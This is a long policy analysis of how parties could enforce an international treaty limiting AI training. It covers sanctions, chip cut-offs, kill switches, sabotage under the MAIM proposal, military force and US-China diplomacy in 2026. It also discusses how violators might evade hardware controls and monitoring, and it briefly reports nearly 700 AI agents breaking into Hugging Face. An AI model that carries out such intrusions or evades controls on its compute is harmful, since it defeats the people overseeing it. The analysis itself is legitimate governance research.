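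A finished model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it takes more equipment because the chips must hold the weights in memory. But the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model.

Taking away the violator's data centres would still be worthwhile. A site with 100,000 H100s could run 6,250 copies of that model at once, and the number of copies limits how much research, hacking or weapons design the violator can do with the model.

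Scher and colleagues accept a similar compromise for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. The draft treaty would let people keep using those models but forbid anyone to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. If the other parties cannot retrieve a violator's model, they could take the same approach and prevent large improvements to it.

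If a violator publishes a more efficient way to train models, every other state can use it too, including those that kept the agreement. Penalizing the violator would not undo this, so the remaining parties would have to lower the compute threshold for everyone.

These limits affect what the enforcers should ask for. A demand for chips is easier to enforce than a demand to delete the model, and the violator can more easily prove that it has complied.

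### How the possible responses compare

Nobody has tried any of these responses against a prohibited training run, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost to the enforcers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pressure | Days | Very little | Clears up misunderstandings, may stop a plan |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Lost trade | May persuade the violator to give up chips |
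| Cutting off chips and equipment | Years, if the violator has a large stock | Lost sales | Slows the growth of its computing power |
| Switching off its chips | Minutes to days, if the controls exist | Exposing their own chips to the same controls | Stops a run and most large-scale use |
| Sabotage | Days to weeks, if prepared | Retaliation | Delays a run |
| Military force | Days to weeks | War | Destroys chips and buildings |
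| Resuming their own development | Days to months | More danger for everyone | Restores the balance, reverses nothing |

Other governments can protest within hours. A protest may be enough if a company broke the rules without its government's knowledge, or if the government is still deciding whether to go ahead. It is unlikely to stop a government that has already considered how others would react and decided to proceed.

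Even prompt sanctions need months to do serious economic damage, and by then a large data centre could have finished a prohibited training run. Sanctions could still help afterwards, when the other parties want the violator to surrender chips or readmit inspectors. The enforcers would also lose a great deal of trade if they sanctioned the United States or China.

### The enforcement measures in the draft treaty

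Under the November 2025 draft treaty, enforcement starts when one party notifies another that it suspects a violation. The accused party then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the accused party has to open the site within 24 hours.

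If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. The draft treats them as a last resort, after trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A party may skip those steps in an emergency.

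Most serious violations would probably count as emergencies. If the accused party uses its full five days, the Council takes one day to decide and inspectors arrive a day later, the process takes seven days. About 3,300 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so a violator with more chips than that could finish a prohibited run before the inspectors arrived. The ordinary procedure is quick by diplomatic standards, but it is suited only to small sites, slow runs and suspicious construction work.

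Some of the draft's provisions address problems that have weakened enforcement in the past. Governments often argue about what a violator intended, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. Schelling thought compellence needed this kind of assurance, and Iraq never received it in the 1990s.

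Other parties also promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as an act of aggression or retaliate against it. This may keep bystanders out of a conflict, but a government that has just broken the treaty's main rule has little reason to keep the promise when missiles hit its data centre.

States that never join face restrictions from the start. The parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Non-parties could still rent AI chips located in the parties' territory, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest the parties could end this too. Parties may own and make AI chips under supervision, which gives a government a practical reason to join.

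Protective Actions also apply to non-parties. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the article refers to an armed attack. States disagree about whether it covers even an imminent attack, and a training run is much further from an attack than that. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that has not signed it. The parties could agree among themselves to tolerate a strike on a non-party, but the target and its allies would probably call it aggression.

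A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it must remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find withdrawal terms this strict in earlier treaties.

### How long would a chip cut-off take to bite?

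A few companies control most stages of AI chip production. The table combines the accounts of Koopmanschap and Barten and Scher and colleagues.

| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States), the vast majority |
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), the only supplier |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% |
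| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, with no alternative at a comparable scale |

Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC production processes, which probably only two or three plants support. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that in the worst case the parties could stop all production of new AI chips. They think a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today.

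A halt in production does not affect chips that the violator already has. Suppose it starts with a million H100s, loses a fifth of its stock each year to faults and wear, and adds whatever it can make itself. Its stock then changes by

next year's chips = 0.8 × this year's chips + new chips.

The table uses invented numbers to show the violating party's position after five years without imports. At the start of that period, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take it 23 days.

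| Situation | H100s after five years | Time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 330,000 | 71 days |
| 400,000 spare chips in storage | 510,000 | 45 days |
| 100,000 domestic chips a year | 660,000 | 35 days |
| 200,000 domestic chips a year | 1,000,000 | 23 days |

Even with no new chips, the violator could reach the loosest of the proposed limits in about ten weeks. The stockpile delays the decline by two years, but domestic production of 200,000 chips a year would maintain a stock of a million indefinitely. Better algorithms would also let the violator do more with its remaining chips.

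Cutting off a violator's hardware supply would do much more damage if the other parties had abandoned their own limits and kept buying. At the growth rates cited in *From AGI to ASI*, spending and better hardware together multiply the industry's computing power by 3.75 a year. A violator that started level with a rival growing at that rate, but could buy nothing, would have about a fourteenth of the rival's computing power after two years. It would not fall behind in this way if the other parties were still limiting their own hardware.

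American export controls on China are the closest real test of cutting off a country's chip supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Chinese companies stockpiled before some of the rules took effect, and Chinese factories learned to make AI chips with older lithography machines. Nearly four years later, Finke estimates that Chinese models are still only about seven months behind American ones. Smuggling and repeated changes to the rules weakened the controls, so a complete cut-off would probably have a larger effect.

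Nobody can say with confidence how long China would need to replace every foreign supplier. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years", which could mean either a minor delay or a decisive one. The United States would be much harder to cut off, because its own companies design most of the chips and make some of the memory.

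Restricting chipmaking equipment has a slower but longer-lasting effect. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, whereas a chip factory can supply a country for many. Existing factories would keep running after a cut-off but would gradually need spare parts and servicing from foreign suppliers. The draft treaty therefore requires the Executive Council's agreement before one party sells this equipment to another, and lets the Council cap annual chip production. Both rules apply before a violation, when the parties can still influence how large a stock a violator would have.

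### Control over one another's chips

The parties could also give one another the means to switch off their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, that new chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several parties, or that states could put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Their draft makes none of these compulsory. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include a form of licensing.

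Licences have an advantage over kill switches when the enforcers disagree. A divided coalition may fail to use a kill switch, but a licence expires unless the parties renew it, so their disagreement stops the violator's chips. Disagreement could also stop the chips of a state that has done nothing wrong, and any party whose approval is needed for renewal could demand concessions in return.

The licence would also have to expire before the violator could reach the computation limit. Ten thousand H100s need 2.3 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a monthly licence would be too long to enforce that limit, but a daily one might work. A million H100s need 23 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a weekly licence would be short enough. The parties could also make a licence expire after a set amount of computation, which would work regardless of how many chips the violator connected.

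This works only if a government that physically possesses the chips cannot defeat the controls. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to each AI chip that decides which other chips it may communicate with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, they thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards controls on the chips themselves and expected such controls to take another two to five years.

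A simpler method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group can run a finished text model, but it cannot efficiently join other groups in a large training run. A violator would have to rewire the data centre first, which inspectors could notice. Ordinary AI services could continue, so the restriction is less disruptive than switching everything off.

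Mutual control also exposes the parties enforcing the agreement. If the United States disabled Chinese data centres, China could disable American ones, and each country would lose services that its companies and public agencies rely on. A hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could also disable data centres. Governments would presumably refuse to put foreign-controlled switches in military computers, so a violator could use those computers for its prohibited run. The switches would be most useful if the parties installed them while they still trusted one another enough to do so, but that is also when they would see the least need for them.

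### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different approach in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could allow it to dominate everyone else, and that a threatened state would disable the rival's project first. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

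Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state could first spy on a rival's AI project and covertly degrade its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres if nothing else worked. To keep this stable, MAIM's proponents want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. MAIM does not need a treaty, since states can threaten sabotage on their own, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect its more stable versions to include verification. They also think the threat of sabotage could make later agreements enforceable.

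Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the scheme's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme does have a red line at "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have said, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

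This example supports them less than they suggest. Everyone would notice a power cut across the United States, but a laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems with no outward sign. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, that this problem is bigger than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Poor visibility and sudden advances could lead a state to attack too early or fail to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race towards superintelligence carries these risks, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but that does not show that MAIM would work.

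The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, argues that it could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right about the speed, his objection is decisive, but nobody has evidence from a real case.

Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage can stop a project at all. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground, and that most AI companies have weak security. But Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places might be able to train a model together. A violator with a million chips could spread them over 200 such sites, and an attacker would have to disable most of the sites.

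Sabotage may also only slow a run down. Suppose a run needs T days of work and each attack costs the violator d days, with one attack every m days. The run then takes

T × m/(m − d) days.

If an attack every 20 days sets a 90-day training run back by 10 days, the run takes 180 days. Attacks stop the run completely only if each one sets it back by at least as many days as pass before the next. The delay could still be valuable, because it gives the other parties three more months to agree on something else.

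Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues make a related objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or others sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Iklé made the same objection to threats that only restore the previous balance. In the earlier model of violations, if detection and a response each have a 90% chance, sabotage works half the time and there is no other penalty, the violator can still expect to keep 59.5 of its gain of 100.

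Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Protecting a project against attack uses up money and time. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods may push developers towards safer ones, and a government that protects its project and refuses all talks has made its intentions clear. These benefits are real but limited to slowing a violation and learning more about it.

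The most serious objection concerns escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers make their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which between nuclear powers risks nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But the same protection keeps criminals and other governments from stealing model weights, and Scher and colleagues want developers to have more of it. A company cannot easily prevent theft while leaving its systems open to sabotage by a rival.

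They also argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on the target knowing who attacked it. This is true if the aim is only to damage the project. But to make a government stop, an attacker has to convey what it objects to and when the attacks will end, which it cannot do through a covert attack that looks like a technical fault.

### Military force and renewed development

A missile can destroy a data centre within hours of the order, and Scher and colleagues expect that the parties could shut down data centres without much collateral damage. But many data centres are near cities, and the draft treaty does not require countries to move them. Attacking a nuclear-armed violator could start a war that does far more harm than the attack prevents. The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites also left inspectors unable to find its uranium, and model weights are much easier to move than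 uranium.

If the model is still in training, the delay from a strike depends mainly on how quickly the violator can replace its chips. At the pace of the fastest build so far, a state with spare chips could resume within months. If it cannot buy replacements, the same strike could delay it for years. Force and a chip cut-off would therefore achieve much more together than separately, provided the cut-off was in place before the violator could stockpile chips.

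Other parties could instead resume their own development. They could start quickly because the draft treaty lets members keep large data centres for permitted work, though their researchers might need longer to catch up after years on other projects. The United States would find this easiest, while a country with few chips could not realistically threaten to do it. Like any withdrawal in kind, resuming would add to the shared danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

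The other parties could respond by partly relaxing the agreement. Finke treats the relaxation of an AI agreement as a series of increases in the compute limit, each of which leaves the rest of the agreement in force. After a violation, the other parties could make one such increase for themselves, under continued inspection, and reverse it if the violator gave up its chips. They would recover part of what they had lost without starting an unrestricted race. The violator might still consider the violation worthwhile, so the parties would need to combine the increase with a separate penalty.

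### When reputation is the main restraint

Most of these responses require the other parties to have prepared something in advance, such as switches in the chips or a shared plan to stop exports. Finke examines what happens if they have not. He hopes that signatories will one day hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but he analyzes a more pessimistic case in which the NATO countries and China sign an agreement and none of them can halt another's development. The great powers then face only minor material pressure to comply, and their main reason to do so is the damage that a violation would do to their reputation.

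Reputation has an advantage over the other tools because each government can decide to trust the violator less without waiting for a council or a coalition. That loss of trust may also make it harder for the violator to negotiate agreements unrelated to AI.

But the fear of losing a good reputation deters a government less when it has more to gain from cheating. Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with countries that lack it, but he is unsure that they will. A government that expected its new system to make it largely independent of foreign goods, researchers and allies would worry less about losing other countries' trust, and it would also be most tempted to cheat.

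If the parties lack material means of enforcement, they may have to settle for a milder agreement. Finke argues that a signatory is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, and that it will tolerate fewer restrictions when the others cannot halt its development. This helps explain why he proposes four months' notice and an easier exit, while Scher and colleagues want a departing state to surrender its chips. A state could refuse to surrender them just as it could break any other rule, so this requirement is credible only if the remaining parties are able and willing to take the chips out of use themselves.

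## Would the United States, China and the chip-making states act together?

Governments that now compete over AI chips would have to cooperate to take a violator's chips out of use. The United States and China build nearly all frontier AI systems, and companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States control most of the hardware supply. No agreement exists, so no violation has tested these governments, but their diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of what they might do.

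### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China to exchange views on risks and benefits, as well as a channel for communicating about incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including today's systems. China published its own version the next day. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and neither limits what either country may build. Beijing's version kept the term "AI", but its foreign ministry later said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

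Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government that had spotted a suspicious training run could use such a channel to ask about it quickly, but the other side has not promised to answer.

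Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who manages relations with China, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release, but warned that "our interests will not always coincide". ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow AI development.

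The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The public knows of this understanding only from American officials. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

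TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Until they do, neither could easily show that the other had broken the promise.

Both governments had also promised another exchange under the dialogue by the end of November. Reporting up to late November mentions no separate session, although the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trade diplomacy had progressed further by then. A new working group on farm goods first met on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

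### Neither government has offered to slow down

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Some weeks earlier, he had asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. These statements are compatible if the regulations do not affect the pace of development.

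The evidence that China does not want to slow down is weaker, because the claim comes from Trump. Xi repeatedly calls for AI to stay under human control, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. But a government can favour human control and still build AI as fast as it can, and reports of the two summits do not show Xi proposing any limit on training.

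### What the leader and the follower want

American officials see their lead in AI as the source of their bargaining power. Bessent said in May that he did not think China would be in talks with the United States if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In November he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A government that believes this would be tempted to answer a Chinese violation by speeding up its own development, since it could start without asking other countries to join.

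A limit on training would keep China in second place, but it would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead. How Beijing weighs these effects depends on how large it thinks the gap is. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead, while Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". Both could be right, because Chinese developers also use stockpiled, smuggled and rented foreign chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He suggested that September's limited results might already be near the most the relationship allows.

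According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said in July that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. If each government thinks the other needs an agreement more, each will expect the other to bear more of the burden of enforcing it.

The dispute over chips also makes enforcement harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States cannot punish a future violation by withholding chips that it already withholds. It still licenses sales of one older Nvidia chip, the H200. Bessent reported few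 Chinese orders for it, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own supply. A cut-off would do less harm to China if it depended less on foreign chips.

### Chip-making states, middle powers and companies

The states that control chip production have little say in the US-China dialogue, although a cut-off would not work without them. Most of them already cooperate with the United States. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict further equipment. Both acted under American pressure and at some cost to their own companies. Beijing could retaliate against the large factories that South Korea's two big memory makers run in China.

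Whether these states would join a response depends heavily on who the violator is.

| Violator | Who would have to act | Why they might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller state | The United States, China and the chip-making states | One of the two powers may be the violator's ally or supplier |
| China | The United States and the chip-making states | Chinese retaliation, and few sales left to cut off |
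| The United States | China and the chip-making states | The chip makers depend on American customers and, in most cases, on American military protection |

A joint response to an American violation looks least likely. Taiwan would have to stop making chips for Nvidia, which would anger the government that supplies most of its weapons. It would also be upholding the agreement alongside China, which claims the island, and would worry about what China might demand in return for cooperating. Albania lost several towns in a bargain of that kind in 1913. In Shenzhen, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan at the same meeting where he asked for coordination on AI risks.

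Countries that neither lead in AI nor control chips could still help a violator evade a cut-off, because Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres. The American rule of November also increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which predates the current dialogue, argues that such middle powers have no leverage over Washington and Beijing. They know less about AI than the governments they would like to restrain, and they fear losing access to American chips and models. The two powers may also see any proposal from these countries as an attempt to catch up.

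In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments coordinate how fast AI advances. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It would lose customers if it slowed down alone, but far fewer if its rivals had to slow down too. This suggests that if another country broke an agreement, AI companies would probably support enforcement that looked likely to work, and otherwise press their own governments to lift the limits. Chip companies have different interests from model developers because they would lose sales in a cut-off.

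### Does a shared danger make interests converge?

When a state breaks a border treaty, most of the other parties lose nothing of their own. Some writers expect a breach of an AI agreement to be different because, if nobody can control a sufficiently capable system, it threatens every country, including the one that built it, and every government has a reason to stop it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on governments coming to share this fear. Some people who build AI have similar worries. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

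Rival states have acted together against a shared danger. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the site, and the two superpowers and several Western European governments pressed South Africa to cancel the test. It did so within weeks but went on building bombs in secret.

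That case is encouraging if a smaller state breaks an AI agreement, but the superpowers were restraining another state and gave up nothing themselves. The United States and China are the states best able to break an AI agreement. A government that starts a prohibited training run has presumably decided that the danger is small or that its own engineers can manage it. The other governments may agree that this judgment is wrong, but each still has a reason to leave the burden of stopping the run to others.

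### Leicht: the incentives may never align

Leicht doubts that governments will agree on preventive rules, because he thinks no large AI power has a real incentive to offer terms that the others could accept. In his view, many advocates wrongly treat international AI governance as a coordination problem, in which a clever enough design would satisfy everyone.

He argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI. It could regulate its own companies by domestic law, and it mostly wants unrelated things from other countries, such as military bases, intelligence and manufacturing. If China led the effort, the United States would distrust anyone who joined. Verification would require both powers to expose model weights and training methods that they increasingly guard as strategic secrets. He says researchers have made verification more technically feasible without persuading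 suspicious governments to trust it.

Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites an American plan, which he dates to late 2024, to sort countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. It put India in the middle tier and divided the European Union. Leicht argues that governments would have fought over their places if they had understood what chips would mean for their economies and security, but few fought. Governments' views also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation. When AI became a political issue, heads of government reopened compromises that officials had already reached, and the law nearly failed.

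He therefore expects leaders to make narrow deals in response to particular crises, such as a serious AI cyberattack or a dangerous system reaching a hostile group. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from rival powers, though he admits that it did not last. He wants experts to draft short, separable proposals so that leaders have them ready when a crisis comes.

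The events of 2026 fit much of this account. The United States chose a bilateral deal with China and rejected broader regulation, and each government promised only to talk and to report accidents. The deal also followed alarming incidents, including one in July when nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Bessent was already describing talks with China in May, so the July incident cannot fully explain the deal. Leicht may therefore underestimate how far governments will prepare before a crisis, although a dialogue requires much less of them than a limit on training would.

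Under his alternative, leaders can make a deal in a crisis about misuse of existing systems, but a violator with a large data centre could finish a prohibited run before they met. His argument is also about the difficulty of making agreements, which the parties to an existing agreement have already overcome once. His point about changing views still applies to enforcement. A government that signed because it feared mass unemployment may see no reason to make large sacrifices when the violation instead raises the danger of losing control of AI.

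### How beliefs about risk split a coalition

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on what each government believes. Suppose another state has violated the agreement. Joining a response costs a government 60 in lost trade and retaliation. If the violation stands, the government loses 40 by falling behind, and with probability p the new system causes a disaster that costs it 1,000. If enforcement is certain to work, it is the better choice when

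60 < 40 + 1,000p, so p > 2%.

If enforcement works only half the time, the government pays 60 and still faces the violation in half of all cases. It should then enforce when

60 + ½(40 + 1,000p) < 40 + 1,000p, so p > 8%.

A state that is not in the AI race has no lead to lose, so fear of disaster is its only reason to act.

| Chance that enforcement works | Risk needed if falling behind costs 40 | Risk needed if it costs nothing |
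|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% |
| 25% | 20% | 24% |

The cost of enforcement is also uncertain. If enforcement carried a 3% chance of a war that cost another 1,000, its average cost would rise from 60 to 90, and the 2% and 8% figures would become 5% and 14%.

In the next example, three governments face the same losses, including the 40 for falling behind, but disagree about the risk. Enforcement always works if all three join, half the time if two join, and a quarter of the time if only one does.

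| Government | Its estimate of the risk | Loss if all accept | Loss if all enforce | Gain from enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| B | 5% | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 1% | 50 | 60 | −10 |

C stays out because it expects to lose 10 by joining. Without C, enforcement works only half the time, so joining is worthwhile for B only if it believes the risk is above 8%. B believes it is 5%, so it drops out too. A would then have to act alone, with a one-in-four chance of success. That is worthwhile only if A believes the risk is above 20%, so A also accepts the violation. C's scepticism has therefore ended a joint response from which A and B expected to gain 130 between them.

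Nobody knows what numbers Washington and Beijing would use. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more measured, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. But Xi gives up nothing by sounding measured, and a leader who sounds relaxed in public may have more worried advisers. The dialogue could help if the two governments share their test results, but only where they actually disagree about the risk and aren't just posturing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risk the most realistic short-term goal.

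### What could bring a reluctant government in?

In the example, A and B can repair the coalition by compensating C. A payment of 11 is enough, and they could afford up to 130. Even a government that saw no risk would need only slightly more than 20. The payment doesn't have to involve AI. In September the United States and China agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and agreed that China would buy American coal, so they already have things to trade. The powers also paid a violator to comply in 1913, when they promised Montenegro a loan.

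Payments like these go to the government that worries least, so every government has a reason to sound less worried than it is. C could demand far more than 11, since nobody can check what it believes. The violator can also bid for C's support. If the violation is worth 100 to the violator, it cannot outbid A and B while they are willing to spend 130. But if A thought the risk was 5%, as B does, the two could offer only 60, and the violator would outbid them.

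*Benefit sharing* is a more lasting method. States with advanced AI would give the other parties access to approved systems, computing power or the resulting medicines and technology as long as the agreement held. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly allows states that renounce nuclear weapons to take part in civilian nuclear trade and research.

Suppose every party receives benefits worth 20 that end if a violation goes unanswered. A party then loses 60 whether it accepts the violation or enforces the agreement, not counting the harm from any disaster. Even a slight risk of disaster therefore makes enforcement the better choice if it is certain to work. If it works half the time, the risk needed to justify it falls from 8% to 6%. A state that does not believe in the danger could still join to protect its benefits.

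The United States and China would find it hard to arrange sharing of the most capable AI systems. Sharing would reduce the lead Washington wants to keep, and China might not want to rely on services that an American company could switch off. Smaller states have less to lose from relying on others. They could also play the two powers off against each other, as some may already be doing through China's AI partnerships.

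The form of the benefit also affects how easily it can be withdrawn after a breach. A state that breaks the agreement keeps the chips it has bought, but the owner of a data centre can cut off rented computing power the same day. The United States now licenses sales of H200 chips to China while restricting China's remote access to advanced chips abroad. It has reasons to restrict remote access, because it is hard to tell from outside what a tenant is training, and a tenant can send the finished weights home. But under an agreement that put inspectors in those data centres, rented computing power would be easier to withdraw than chips already in China.

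## Who decides on the response, and can one party block it?

A coalition still needs a rule for deciding when it will act, and the rule matters most when the violator or one of its allies has a vote. Suppose five governments sit on a council. If a violation is real, each member without a special interest has an 80% chance of supporting a response, independently of the others. If the accusation is false, each has a 10% chance of believing it. These numbers are invented to illustrate what each rule does.

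| Situation | All five must agree | Three must agree | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation by a non-member | 33% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Real violation by a member | 0% | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| Real violation by a member with a protector on the council | 0% | 51% | 99% |
| False accusation against a non-member | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity almost never punishes an innocent state, but it blocks a response to about two in three violations, even when no council member has a reason to protect the violator. If each of five members has an 80% chance of voting to respond to a real violation, all five do so only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If one government's vote is enough, almost every violation leads to a response, but so do two in five false accusations. These figures assume that governments vote independently, but in practice they influence one another. A decision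 to respond also does not guarantee an effective response.

### Baruch: punishment without a veto

The United States tried to remove the veto at the start of the nuclear age. On 14 June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. Once the system was operating, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch (1946) pointed out in *The Baruch Plan* that if only the authority could lawfully run such plants, seeing anyone else operate one would be an unambiguous danger signal. The parties would then have had little to argue about when deciding whether a violation had taken place.

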